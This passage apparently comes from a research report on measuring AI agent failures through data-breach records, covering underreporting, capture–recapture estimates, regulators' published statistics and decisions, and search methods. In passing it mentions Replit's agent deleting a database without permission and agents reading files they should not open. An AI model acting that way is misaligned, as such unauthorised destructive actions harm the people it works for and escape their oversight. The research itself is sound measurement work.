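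Losing reports of moderate-risk breaches might only modestly weaken the evidence that a type of failure occurs, because organisations would still report severe cases. But it would seriously impair the measurement of trends. The number of reports would fall sharply in the year the threshold changed, perhaps just as organisations were giving agents more clerical work, and a reader of the annual totals could wrongly conclude that agents had become safer. The UK could offer a partial check if it kept its present rules, because its regulator would still collect reports of the moderate-risk breaches that EU regulators no longer saw.

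## How many failures go unreported, and which kinds

Even when the law requires a report, an agent failure becomes public evidence only if several other things happen. Somebody has to notice the failure and the organisation has to file. The regulator then has to publish something about the case, and the published text has to reveal that an agent was involved. The chance that a failure becomes visible is therefore a product of five shares:

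visible = noticed × reportable × reported × published × recognisable as involving an agent

Each share is a fraction of the cases counted in the previous one. For example, "reported" is the share of noticed and reportable failures that the organisation reports.

There seem to be no measurements of the share of agent failures lost at each step before publication, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose agents cause 1,000 failures in a year and organisations notice half of them, which leaves 500. The law requires a report for 40% of those, or 200, and organisations report 100 of them. The regulator publishes details of ten, and two of those accounts mention an agent. A researcher would therefore find two of the 1,000 failures. If organisations noticed every failure and the other shares stayed the same, the researcher would find four.

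Some kinds of failure are probably much more likely than others to become visible. If every kind had the same chance, two cases could still be useful, and a larger collection would show roughly the right mix. In another invented example, agents send 10,000 emails to the wrong person and wrongly change 10,000 records without telling anyone. The recipient of a stray email often complains, but it may be months before anyone looks at a changed record.

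| Cases left after each stage | Misdirected emails | Silent record changes |
|---|---|---|
| All failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Noticed | 8,000 | 500 |
| Reportable | 4,000 | 300 |
| Reported | 2,400 | 120 |
| Published | 240 | 12 |
| Recognisable as involving an agent | 60 | 3 |

The two failures are equally common, but the breach records contain twenty misdirected emails for every record change. More data would not correct this ratio. With a hundred times as many failures, the breach records would contain 6,000 misdirected emails and 300 record changes, and a reader would only be more confident in the wrong ratio. Even if record changes were five times as common as misdirected emails, the breach records would still contain four times as many misdirected emails as record changes.

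Most of the gap arises at the first stage, where people notice sixteen times as many emails as record changes. The last two shares are the same for both types, so they don't contribute to the gap. If the regulator published every report, the records would contain ten times as many cases but have the same distortion.

### What researchers have measured for ordinary breaches

The best evidence on these shares comes from data breaches and cybercrime in general. Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, used differences between US state laws to estimate how many breaches stay out of public view. They modelled the number of breaches per organisation in each state and sector, using about 1,500 breaches from 2014 and 2015 collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit. They assumed that hospitals, for example, are equally likely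 to suffer a breach in every state. If one state's hospitals show more breaches, the likely reason is that its law makes more of them visible.

Of the legal rules, publishing companies' notification letters mattered most. States where the attorney general published the letters had 43% more known breaches than states where companies did not have to inform the attorney general. Where the attorney general received the letters but did not publish them, the increase was only 5% and could easily have been chance. States that required companies to inform credit agencies had 34% more known breaches, and states that exempted breaches the company itself judged harmless had 21% fewer.

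The model predicts that 1,264 breaches would have been known in 2015, instead of 781, if every state had adopted both disclosure rules and dropped the exemption. By that estimate, almost four in ten of those breaches stayed hidden because of gaps in the law alone. The prediction leaves out breaches that nobody detected and those that companies concealed illegally. It is also rough, because the 95% interval for the effect of publication runs from 7% to 93%, and the dataset assigns each breach to the state of the company's headquarters, regardless of where the affected people lived.

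Publication also revealed smaller breaches. The median known breach was smallest in the states that published letters. In states where the attorney general received letters but did not publish them, and credit agencies were not notified, the median was 6,000 records. Without publication, a breach probably becomes known because one of many affected customers tells a journalist. If an agent sent one customer's invoice to another, the error would rarely become known that way.

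Even dramatic events can be missing from official records. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) documents 374 ransomware attacks on US health care providers from 2016 to 2021. The federal health regulator's public breach database lacked 84 of them, more than a fifth. Some may have affected fewer than 500 people, the threshold for publication, and some providers may have thought they did not have to report attacks that encrypted data without removing it. The true gap is probably larger, because the regulator's database was one of the sources for the 374 cases.

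Organisations report few of the less dramatic events to regulators. The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* found that 43% of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, and that 40% of these had told anyone outside the business about the most disruptive one. Among the 204 businesses that told someone other than an IT provider or parent company, 2% told the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator. For charities the figure was 16%. Most of the events were phishing attempts, and many would have affected no personal data, so the businesses that didn't tell the regulator did not necessarily break the law.

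The last of the five shares depends partly on how people search. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search of two incident databases had not selected, and found 23 that belonged in their collection. At that rate, the search would have missed almost 230 incidents in total, compared with the 695 they kept. Those databases exist to describe AI incidents, so a search would be much more likely to miss a breach notification that barely mentions the software.

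### Estimating missing cases from overlapping lists

When two incomplete lists cover the same kind of event, their overlap gives some idea of what both have missed. Biologists developed the method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them. If a tenth of the next catch carries a mark, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two lists, the formula is:

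estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both

Wang and colleagues report figures that fit this formula, although they do not make the calculation. They looked at 20 incidents with "agent" in the title in one database and 16 in the other, and six appeared in both. The estimated total is 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53. The two lists together contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both.

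The result is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. The estimate would have been 80 incidents with an overlap of four, or 40 with an overlap of eight. Douglas Chapman's standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate to 50, with a 95% interval from about 30, the number already seen, to 72.

The bigger problem is that the method assumes the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second. Both databases draw on media reports, so well-known incidents tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low.

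The result can be far too low. Suppose 300 agent failures happen and journalists write about 60 of them. Each database finds a random half of those 60, so each holds 30 and they share about 15. The formula then gives 30 × 30 ÷ 15, or 60, which is the right total for failures in the press but misses the other 240. For the same reason, the figure of 53 is at best an estimate of the agent incidents that could have attracted coverage, not of all agent failures.

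One list can also contain data copied from the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), which describes an aviation accident dataset, leaves out a planned capture–recapture estimate for this reason. The dataset had already imported the two outside lists needed for the comparison, so the overlap would have measured only how well the import had worked. Kumar and colleagues' agent registry would have a similar problem, because they searched existing incident databases to fill it. They merged 115 duplicates and warn that such duplicates cannot show how many events went undisclosed.

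Other errors make the estimate too high. If the two databases gave the same incident different titles, and only one title contained the word "agent", comparing titles could miss the overlap. Databases may also accept different kinds of incident. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and a monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, held 9,218, under slightly different definitions. If a case falls outside one database's definition, the formula wrongly treats it as a case that the database happened to miss. However, the two media-based databases both depend on journalists, and that seems likely to matter more than these errors.

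Dependence between logs can make an estimate badly wrong, as shown by an experiment in which the true number was known. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and repeatedly shut down the components that forwarded two of its logs, so both logs lost records at the same times. An estimate from these two logs was on average 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions. Its 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 of 277 runs.

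The method worked much better with a different kind of record, the state in which the agent had left the data. The interval then contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs (97%). Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, and counting them all as misses would lower the success rate to 90%. In a separate simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that the end state could not reveal. The success rate fell from about 95% to 19%, but the intervals barely widened, so a user would have had no warning.

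Two databases that rely on the same journalists tend to miss the same failures, much as two logs that fail together do. A list from a different source, such as complaints from affected people, would probably improve an estimate of unreported failures more than a third media-based database would.

### Two estimates of unrecorded cybercrime

In *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks*, Meurs, Junger and colleagues (2025) linked 434 police reports of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022 with 69 cases from a firm that helps victims recover and 61 entries from leak sites, where criminals name victims who refuse to pay. After they merged duplicates, 477 attacks remained. With three lists, they could allow for some dependence between them, for example if companies that hire a recovery firm are also more likely to go to the police.

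The three lists contained 57 attacks on companies with more than 250 employees, and the study estimated that another 81 were missing, for a total of 138. The abstract gives 41% as the share of these attacks that companies reported to the police, but 41% is the share on any of the three lists (57 of 138). The police list contained 48, or about 35%. For companies with 51 to 250 employees, 40% of attacks were on at least one list and 34% were on the police list.

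These estimates are useful but less certain than they look. When the team allowed for a link between police reports and leak sites in the model, the estimated number of missing attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. They attributed the increase to the data on small companies, and the estimate returned to 81 when they excluded those companies. Their estimate of the yearly risk for large companies, 1.3%, is also well below the 3.2% in a survey by the Dutch statistics office. They consider the two figures consistent, partly because the survey may include attempted attacks and companies that were affected only indirectly. The difference could also mean that their estimate is too low.

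They rejected their own estimate for companies with up to 50 employees. The model put the missing attacks at 2,373, with an interval from 1,273 to 7,057, and other versions of the model gave estimates from 751 to 11,978. The estimates probably varied so much because the lists hardly overlapped. Only 12 of the 332 known attacks on small companies appeared on more than one list, compared with 19 of 57 for large companies. When so few cases overlap, moving a handful of them changes the estimate greatly. Lists of agent failures would probably look more like the small-company data.

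*Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026), a preliminary conference paper, uses a different method that needs only one list. It treats the chance that a crime is on record as the chance that it happens multiplied by the chance that it gets recorded, a shorter version of the product for agent failures. To separate the two, the method relies on factors that change only one of them. The outbreak of a war might lead to more attacks without changing companies' willingness to report them, while a new reporting law might affect only reporting.

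One study used police records to estimate the true rate of cybercrime against companies in two Swiss cantons. In an average month, 0.03% of companies in St Gallen and 0.01% in Zug had a recorded incident. The estimated true rates were 9.8% to 17.9% in St Gallen and 2.4% to 10.8% in Zug, which would mean the police recorded fewer than one incident in a hundred.

It is hard to know how much weight to give this. The method works only if each factor affects either crime or reporting but not both, and nobody can test that directly because nobody observes the two separately. Company size is on the paper's list of possible influences on crime, but it very probably affects reporting too. The estimates for St Gallen also look high. If 10% of companies suffered an incident each month, about 70% would suffer at least one in a year, unless criminals kept returning to the same victims. In the UK government's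 survey, 19% of businesses said they had been victims of cybercrime in the past year, though they could count only the crimes they had noticed. The Swiss paper makes it plausible that many crimes go unreported, but it doesn't establish how many.

Ransomware is close to the best case for detection, because the attacker locks the victim's files and demands money, and leak sites list victims without their control. When an agent fails without an attacker, no criminal announces the failure to the victim or on a leak site. Some of these failures still come to light through the agent or tool itself. The Ontario hospital learned of the recording from the tool's own email, and Replit's agent reported that it had deleted the database without permission, but an agent can report only the mistakes it detects.

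The share of agent failures that reach any list is therefore probably below the roughly 40% that Meurs and colleagues found for larger companies, perhaps far below. The comparison is imperfect because the law requires companies to report serious data breaches. That requirement should raise the share, but it does little to get failures reported when nobody has noticed them.

### Which organisations and failures the records miss

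Coverage bias arises because some failures are more likely than others to enter the records, and the organisation's sector makes a large difference. Bisogni and colleagues found about four times as many known breaches per organisation in finance as in retail and other businesses, nine times as many in health care and twelve times as many in education. Breaches may actually happen more often in some sectors, and separate federal laws apply to finance and health care, but detection and reporting probably differ too. Only 29 of the letters from retail and other businesses described an unintended disclosure, compared with the 51 expected from the pattern across all sectors, while hacking was more common than expected. The researchers read this as a sign that these companies miss or do not report accidental leaks. An email sent to the wrong person by a shop's AI agent may therefore be less likely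 to enter the records than one sent by a hospital's agent.

Size has a similar effect. In the UK survey, 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack, compared with 42% of those with fewer than ten employees. The survey report suggests that smaller organisations may have weaker monitoring. Large businesses were also more likely to have a formal plan for responding to incidents (76% compared with 21%). About 45% of large businesses had adopted some AI tools, compared with 21% of all businesses. Breach records will therefore probably contain many agents used by large organisations with IT departments, and few used by small firms.

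Differences between countries can be larger still, as the 55-fold gap between Dutch and Italian notification rates suggests. DLA Piper's survey, as ComplianceHub.wiki summarises it, counts more notifications in the Netherlands than in the much larger Germany, so Dutch organisations would be overrepresented in pooled European records. In the US, the available evidence depends heavily on whether states publish the notifications they receive. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 22 states required companies to notify the attorney general as of 2019, but only ten published the details.

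*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) points out that public AI incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, so they would not fill these gaps evenly. Kumar and colleagues searched in English and sometimes relied on English summaries of events elsewhere. An agent failure at a Polish clinic could be missing from both the press and the registry, even if the clinic had reported it properly.

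Whether a failure is reported probably depends most on its type, because the type determines who might notice. An outsider sees a misdirected email, and customers complain when a service goes down. When an agent uses a valid account to read files it should not have opened, nobody experiences a disruption. The closest human equivalent is an employee who misuses legitimate access. In the letters that Bisogni and colleagues analysed, notice of such insider breaches took about five times as long to reach the affected people as notice of unintended disclosures. Agents differ from employees who have something to hide, but their actions may look just as normal to a security system.

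### Staying silent and reporting too much

An organisation that discovers a breach can save money by keeping quiet. It avoids paying for letters, call centres and lawyers, and perhaps avoids losing customers, but it risks a penalty and a worse scandal if the story comes out later. Bisogni and colleagues found no significant effect from caps on fines or from customers' right to sue. They think companies worry more about their reputation, which would explain why known breaches increased when credit agencies had to be told. But their data can't show what managers were thinking, and the increase may have happened simply because the agencies passed the news on.

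Organizations probably leave many breaches unreported without meaning to hide them. In the UK survey, 72% of the businesses that did not report their worst breach said it was not significant enough, and 10% did not know whom to tell. Agent failures could easily go unreported for the same reasons. An employee who corrects an agent's mistake within minutes may see it as a software bug rather than something to show a privacy lawyer.

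Other incentives lead to too many reports. When a regulator keeps notifications private, a company can report with little risk to its reputation, and doing so protects it against being accused later of staying silent. Bisogni and colleagues expected European companies to "over inform" regulators for this reason. They noted that Dutch organisations had reported 2,300 breaches in the first quarter of 2017, more than their estimate for the whole US in 2015. The Dutch figure includes many small incidents, so the gap mostly reflects differences between the two systems.

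An organisation can report a breach and still leave out the agent's role. A company that sells AI products has a reason to describe the cause as a configuration error or a human mistake, while a company that bought the agent may prefer to blame the vendor's AI. Both descriptions could be partly true. These incentives may therefore affect whether a breach can be recognised as an agent failure more than whether the company reports it.

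### Failures without a trace, and counts without a denominator

Some agent failures leave no trace in the final data. Theodoro's record of the end state could not show actions that the agent or someone else later overwrote or undid. If an agent changes a patient's address and a clerk later enters a new one, the final record looks normal, although letters may have gone to a stranger in the meantime. An agent that only reads data leaves it unchanged. An access log may show this activity, but many organisations will not keep the log for long or have a reason to check it.

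Logs can also record too little detail. In one of Theodoro's tests, 86% of an agent's 1,283 actions used a tool that could run many operations from a single script. The logs recorded each script as one call, without listing its operations. An investigator could still read the script if the log had kept its text, but counting log entries would miss most of what the agent did.

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases they happened to miss. It cannot count failures that no list could contain, because these do not affect the overlap. Breach records are therefore likely to be weakest on unnoticed errors in data, even though these may do harm for longer than a deletion that everyone notices at once.

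Even a complete count of failures would give no rate without a denominator, such as the number of tasks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reported failures rise from 50 to 100 in a year while the number of tasks rises from one million to five million. The rate would fall from 50 to 20 per million tasks even though the count doubled. Public collections rarely provide a denominator, partly because, as Kumar and colleagues point out, people seldom report when safeguards worked.

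The available figures on AI use are too crude to serve as the denominator for a failure rate. If 21% of UK businesses use AI tools, that is roughly 300,000 businesses. But the figure does not separate agents from chatbots or count the tasks each business gives an agent, which could range from ten a month to ten thousand a day. The denominator also has to match the failures being counted. For a rate of personal data breaches, it should cover tasks that involve personal data, in organisations whose reports the researcher can see.

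Both unknowns enter the same calculation:

failures per task = visible failures ÷ (share that becomes visible × number of tasks)

In the first invented example, two failures were visible out of 1,000, or one in 500. If the agents had carried out a million tasks, they would have failed once in every 1,000 tasks. If one failure in 50 had become visible instead, the same two cases would imply 100 failures, or one in every 10,000 tasks.

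## What regulators publish, and in what detail

Regulators seldom publish the breach notifications themselves. They publish less detailed material, such as counts by category, a table with one row per case, a copy of the letter to the people affected, or occasionally a written decision. Anyone looking for agent failures mainly needs free-text descriptions of the cause, because neither the Dutch nor the Spanish list of causes has an entry for AI.

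### Counts by category

Spain's regulator, the AEPD, publishes unusually detailed statistics. Its *Julio 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026) came out in August and covers 919 filings. It breaks down the 888 submitted through the online form by type of organisation, kind of breach, cause, severity, kinds of data and number of people affected. It also separates accidents from malicious acts, and internal causes from external ones.

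The form has 17 categories for the cause. If an AI customer-service agent attached the wrong invoice to an email, the breach would probably be filed under data sent by mistake, which had 53 filings in July. If an agent merged two patients' files, the breach could be filed under unauthorised changes to data (7 filings), technical incidents (39) or data shown to the wrong person (35). Organisations can choose several causes for one breach, and the 888 filings list 1,283 causes in total.

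The only narrative in the AEPD's monthly PDF is a short note on the month's main trend. In July, criminals were getting into hotels' booking software and using the reservation details to demand payment from guests. If AI agents caused a similar wave of breaches, the note might mention the agents even though the statistical categories could not identify them. The AEPD launched an interactive version of the statistics in spring 2026. It was meant to replace the monthly PDFs, according to apd.cat's *The AEPD launches a tool to monitor breaches in real time* (2026), but the regulator still issued one for July.

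The ODPA, the data protection regulator in the small island jurisdiction of Guernsey, publishes quarterly figures that include how organisations discovered their breaches. This is useful because agent failures differ so much in how easily people notice them. Employees discovered most of the 61 breaches reported in the last quarter of 2025, according to the ODPA's *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*. In the previous quarter, the people affected or other outsiders discovered most breaches.

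Each release also has a short case study. ODPA's *Total breaches down in second quarter of 2026* (2026) describes a doctor who took a phone call during an examination and let the patient overhear another person's health details. A paragraph like this would be enough to show that an agent had caused a breach. But the regulator publishes only about four case studies a year, and it seems to choose them for the lesson they teach.

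### One row for each case

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) publishes a dataset of individual breach reports that anyone can download, going back to the second quarter of 2019. SecurityBrief UK's *Paperwork breaches hit 11,141 in UK over five years* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the dataset ran to the end of 2025, and that an outside firm had used it to count 11,141 breaches involving lost, stolen or wrongly discarded paperwork since 2020.

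The dataset has no names or narratives, and the limitations listed by the ICO (2024) suggest that agents would be hard to find in it. Staff assign each breach to the category that fits best, and if several factors contributed, they record only the most significant one. They generally use the organisation's first report and do not add what it learns later. If a clinic reports missing records on Monday and discovers on Friday that an agent deleted them, the published row will stay the same. The dataset also excludes cases that the ICO moves to a separate system, which may include some of the larger and more serious breaches.

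France's regulator, the CNIL, publishes a similar dataset under an open licence on the government catalogue data.gouv.fr. *Baromètre des fuites de données personnelles* (2026), a yearly barometer from the cybersecurity conference organiser Forum INCYBER, uses this data to count 1,736 notifications with a cause inside the organisation, 385 of them malicious. AI agent failures that involve no adversary would most likely be among the other 1,351, mixed with misdirected emails and lost laptops.

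Some agent failures may be missing from the French data because organisations do not recognise them as breaches. According to CNIL's *Cybersécurité* (2026), 94% of the notifications for 2025 involved a loss of confidentiality. CNIL takes this as a sign that many organisations still do not know that altered or unavailable data can also count as a breach. An agent that corrupts records is therefore less likely to appear in the data than one that leaks them, even when somebody notices the damage.

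A researcher can ask a regulator for more than it publishes, but may not get it. In February 2025 somebody asked the ICO for a more detailed version of its dataset, with company names, industry codes, company size and, for cyber incidents, the suspected attacker. The ICO (2025) refused. It does not routinely ask for most of these details, so staff would have had to look for them in 3,159 case files. Even at one minute per file that would take 52 hours, and the legal limit for a free request is 18 hours. The ICO thought three to five minutes per file was more realistic, or roughly 160 to 260 hours in total.

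Confidentiality was a problem as well as cost. UK law forbids ICO staff from disclosing unpublished information about an identifiable business without lawful authority, so the dataset is anonymous. The ICO added that several harmless details might together identify a company. A request for every case involving an AI agent would probably meet the same objections, unless the ICO had started to record AI in a searchable field. Requests for breach data sometimes succeed elsewhere, as in Australia, where ABC News obtained a dataset of 2,784 breaches.

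### Letters and decisions

California's attorney general posts sample copies of the breach notices that organisations sent to more than 500 residents. The index, *Search Data Security Breaches*, can be downloaded as a spreadsheet, but it contains only the organisation's name and the dates of the breach and the report. Any account of the cause is in the attached notice, so a researcher has to open the notices one by one.

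The letters also arrive late. Among the 50 newest entries in late July 2026, 48 gave a date for the breach, and the median gap between the first date listed and the report was 136 days. Part of that gap is time before anyone noticed the breach. The threshold excludes small errors. Maine's attorney general and the US health department also publish breach lists.

Regulators' decisions give much fuller accounts. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *PHIPA Decision 287* (2025) concerns a family health team that used its medical records software to send prescriptions to pharmacies. When a prescription failed to arrive, the software should have alerted only the prescriber, but it alerted every user with administrator privileges, including some at other clinics, and showed them the patient's name and medication. The health team identified more than 400 of these alerts.

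The decision also explains why the fault lasted so long. The health team could not analyse the software itself and had no direct contact with the organisation behind the prescription feature. The records software supplier did not help at first because it thought administrators were entitled to see the messages. When the commissioner's office asked for the contract, the health team could produce only a standard copy that nobody had filled in or signed.

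The case did not involve AI, but an agent that sent its alerts to the wrong group could cause the same breach. An investigator would need the same facts about access, vendors and contracts to understand it. Spain's statistics might record it only as a "technical incident".

Alberta and Singapore also publish decisions, and the French catalogue includes the CNIL's deliberations back to 1979. GDPRhub, a wiki run by the privacy group noyb, collects and summarises decisions from across Europe.

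| Source | What one entry represents | Timing | Free-text account of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, yearly report | A breach, in one of eight categories | 2025 figures in July 2026 | Only for a few examples |
| Spain, monthly statistics | A filing, including amendments | The following month | No, only a note on the main trend |
| Guernsey, quarterly statistics | A report, including some below the legal threshold | Every quarter | One short case study |
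| UK, case-level data | A reported breach, sometimes on several rows | About three months after the quarter ends | No |
| France, case-level data | A notification | Regular updates | No |
| California, list of notices | One organisation's notice | Median of 136 days after the breach, in a sample of 48 | Yes, in the letters, though often brief |
| Ontario, decisions | A case, or one part of it | Sometimes years | Yes, in detail |

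The sources with the most cases give the least detail about each one. The Dutch figures cover tens of thousands of breaches but don't show how any particular one happened. An Ontario decision explains a single case in depth, but a researcher can't tell from it how common the problem is.

### What the Dutch total counts

The Dutch regulator's figures for 2025 show how difficult it is to interpret even a simple total. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens divides breaches into eight categories:

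| Category | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | 20,567 | 25,189 |
| Email | 3,578 | 4,245 |
| Other | 3,476 | 4,074 |
| Cyberattacks | 6,944 | 2,428 |
| Wrong customer or file | 1,704 | 2,020 |
| Accidental publication | 612 | 688 |
| Lost devices or papers | 657 | 419 |
| Wrongly set access permissions | 301 | 344 |
| Total | 37,839 | 39,407 |

Agents could have caused breaches in most of these categories. For example, if an agent merged patient records, the breach would probably go under "wrong customer or file", while a database deletion might go under "other". The published table does not show whether agents caused none, some or all of the 4,074 breaches in "other".

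The total number of reports rose by 22% between 2024 and 2025 if the 5,407 reports from the AddComm attack, which are counted in the 2024 figure, are excluded. With them included, the total rose by 4%. Reports of cyberattacks rose by 58% without the AddComm reports and fell by 65% with them.

Whether to include AddComm depends on the question. A count of organisations that had to deal with a breach should keep all 5,407 reports, while an estimate of how often attackers succeed should count the attack once. The same choice would arise if a faulty update made a widely used agent email the wrong customers at 5,000 companies. One fault would produce 5,000 breach reports, and a researcher who treated them as independent would greatly overestimate the evidence.

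AddComm was an extreme case, but incidents at a few vendors regularly produce many notifications. In France, incidents at eight processors led to 15% of the 5,629 notifications in 2024 (roughly 840), according to the CNIL (2025), and to 10% of the 6,167 in 2025 (roughly 620).

The number of breach reports per event varies by type of event, so dividing total reports by an average would not reliably give the number of events. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted 136 ransomware attacks in 2025, which led to at least 283 reported breaches, or about two per attack. The 1,742 attacks in which criminals took over accounts led to at least 1,780 reported breaches, or just over one per attack. Agent failures could follow either pattern, depending on whether the fault lay in a shared product or in one company's settings.

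Bulk reporting, which the Dutch regulator opened to more organisations in 2024, creates the opposite problem, because one filing can contain many breaches. Most bulk reports concern misdirected letters, and letters account for about two thirds of the 2025 increase, excluding AddComm. Organisations may have misdirected more letters, or they may have reported more of them because reporting had become easier.

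The regulator also lowered its count of 2025 breaches from 44,374 in its annual report to 39,407 "after correction" in the later breach report, without explaining what had been wrong. This cut the increase over 2024 from 17% to 4%. The correction removed 4,967 breaches, more than the entire email category, and a real change in agent failures could easily be smaller than that.

Regulators also change their definitions. The Dutch regulator's count of ransomware attacks rose from 127 to 136 in 2025, but that was the first year it included attacks that steal data without encrypting them. The new definition may account for the entire increase.

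### Counting the same breach more than once

Other countries' figures also need careful reading. Spain's monthly total counts filings, so it can include the same breach twice, once for the first report and again for an amendment. Of the 888 online filings in July 2026, 158 added information to earlier ones and 422 were initial reports that organisations may later complete. In Guernsey, ten of the 49 reports in the second quarter of 2026 did not meet the threshold for a reportable breach. The UK dataset puts some reports on several rows, so counting rows would overstate the number of reports.

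Two counts of breach notifications in France differ widely. Forum INCYBER reports 8,613 from September 2024 to September 2025, whereas the CNIL's own totals are 5,629 for 2024 and 6,167 for 2025. The different periods probably do not explain the gap, because if both sources counted the same thing, only about 3,200 notifications would remain for the other eleven or so months of 2024 and 2025. One count may include follow-up filings that the other leaves out, but this is a guess.

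In California's list, three farm and food businesses, McClarty Farms, HMC Fresh Foods and Cabot Packing, reported breaches on the same day in July 2026 and gave the same breach date, so the three entries are probably for one event. In Ontario's prescription case, by contrast, the health team and a related clinic reported three problems with their records system, and the commissioner's office opened three files because the causes differed.

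Percentages can also mislead when one type of breach surges. In AEPD's *Abril 2026 Notificaciones de Brechas de Datos Personales* (2026), 48 of 502 online filings, or 9.6%, involved data sent by mistake. By July the number had risen to 53, but the share had fallen to 6.0% because filings about phishing and unauthorised access rose sharply. Someone who saw only the percentages might conclude that organisations, or their agents, had become more careful with email.

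### How regulators choose cases for a decision

There are so few decisions that their value as evidence depends on how regulators choose cases. Only one Dutch breach investigation ended in a fine in 2025, and it concerned HAN, a university of applied sciences.

Inspectors at the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens first judge how well the organisation had thought about security and how it is handling the breach, including whether it has identified the risks, limited the damage and, if the risk is high, told the victims. They often phone the organisation with questions or binding advice. They may then investigate further, sometimes checking the systems on site, and serious cases can end in a fine. The regulator also received 1,376 tips about breaches in 2025 and follows the news, partly to check whether organisations have reported their breaches.

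The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens says in a 2026 paper that it intervenes directly in high-impact hacks and hardly gets round to checking security where no breach has occurred. Under those priorities, an AI agent that quietly misfiles records at a small firm is unlikely to attract its attention. The regulator might open a full investigation if the same agent exposed a hospital's patient list and the hospital failed to warn anyone.

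Spain selects cases in a similar way. *Spain Logs Nearly 2,800 Personal Data Breach Notifications in 2025* (Werner, 2026) reports that the eleven cases referred for inspection that year were severe and showed signs that the organisation had been careless before or after the breach. The AEPD treats a prompt and accurate report as evidence of responsible behaviour. This approach uses scarce inspectors sensibly and probably encourages reporting, but it also means that the organisations most open about an agent's failure may be the least likely to have it described publicly in detail.

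In Ontario, the prescription case reached an adjudicator because important questions were still open when the investigation ended, including whether the health team had protected the data adequately and told the patients. Judging by its file number, the case probably began in 2021, and the decision came in June 2025. If the vendor had fixed the software in the first week and the health team had written to its patients, there might have been no published decision. Published decisions could therefore make slow vendors and poor responses look more typical than they are.

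Some decisions begin with an inspection rather than a notification. The CNIL carries out more than 300 formal inspections a year and checks security in every one. In 2025 it issued 23 sanctions for failings that included at least one in security. The problems it finds most often include weak password rules, unencrypted connections and web addresses that let a visitor open other people's documents by changing a number. Inspectors know how to look for these, but an agent's excessive permissions may be harder to spot. Another common failing, putting new software into use without testing it for vulnerabilities, would apply directly to agents.

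Regulators' priorities also change from year to year. In the UK, the ICO took less enforcement action in 2025 than in 2024, but a much higher proportion of it was against private organisations, and much of it concerned cybersecurity (Jeens and Doyle, 2026, *When an incident is just the tip of the cyber iceberg*). If several decisions about AI agents appeared in 2027, agents might have begun to fail more often, or the regulator might have made them a priority.

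Decisions are detailed because a regulator has to establish what happened before it can say whether anyone broke the law. The organisation also has a chance to respond, so a decision is good evidence that a failure occurred and of how it happened. Decisions are a poor guide to how often such failures occur, because regulators select cases for their severity, the organisation's conduct or an unresolved legal question. Even if seven of ten published decisions on agents involved excessive permissions, these might cause only a small share of agent failures.

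## Finding agent cases among the records

A researcher might start looking for AI agent failures by searching for the word "agent" in letters, decisions and, where a regulator allows it, notifications, though many of the results will be about people.

### Why keywords fail

A search for the word "agent" can match cases that have nothing to do with AI. In Ontario's health privacy law, an agent is a person who handles patients' information on behalf of a hospital or other custodian. *PHIPA Decision 306* (2025), from the province's privacy commissioner (IPC), uses the term for a hospital registration clerk who let a security guard look at patients' records on her screen. Searches in French and Dutch can have the same problem, because French public bodies call their staff *agents* and a Dutch *agent* is a police officer.

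Searching for "AI agent" avoids these people but misses many of the systems. The commissioner's letter about Otter.ai has "AI scribes tool" in its title, and another organisation might write "virtual assistant", "automation" or "system error". A company that files within 72 hours may not yet know that an agent was responsible.

Notices to the people affected cause a different problem, because they may mention a vendor without explaining how the breach happened. Suppose a shop tells customers that "an incident at our customer-service provider" exposed their addresses. The provider's AI agent may have emailed the addresses to strangers, or a thief may have stolen an employee's password. Searching for the names of AI companies doesn't solve this, because the search also finds breaches that no agent caused, such as when someone breaks into an AI company and copies its billing records.

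### A search in six steps

Wang and colleagues' search of two AI incident databases is a good model, although breach records would need some changes at each step.

1. Collect the records and save a dated copy. Wang and colleagues worked from a snapshot of 3,754 records from June 2026. European decisions are harder to gather, because about 28 national regulators issue them separately. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) counts 4,206 enforcement decisions in the GDPR's first five years and names three projects that collect them: GDPRhub, Enforcement Tracker and GDPRxiv. That study needed only the 205 decisions that cite the article on erasing data. No GDPR article is specific to AI agents, so this shortcut isn't available for them.

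2. Translate the records and keep the originals. Product names usually survive translation, but a phrase like "the assistant sent" may not. *Overcoming Language Barriers* (2025) tested language models on 120 privacy policies in German, French, Italian and English. On most items the models scored above 0.9 out of 1 in nearly every language. The results were much less certain for a statement that only websites making automated decisions need, because just three or four policies per language contained it. Rare content may therefore be a bigger obstacle than language.

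3. Retrieve candidates by product name and by phrase. Wang and colleagues checked more than 400 product names by hand and kept 98 that were agents. They added records that the databases had tagged "agentic" and titles containing "agent" or "bot", which gave 979 records. Breach records have no such tag, so a search would depend more on phrases such as "sent automatically" or "without human review".

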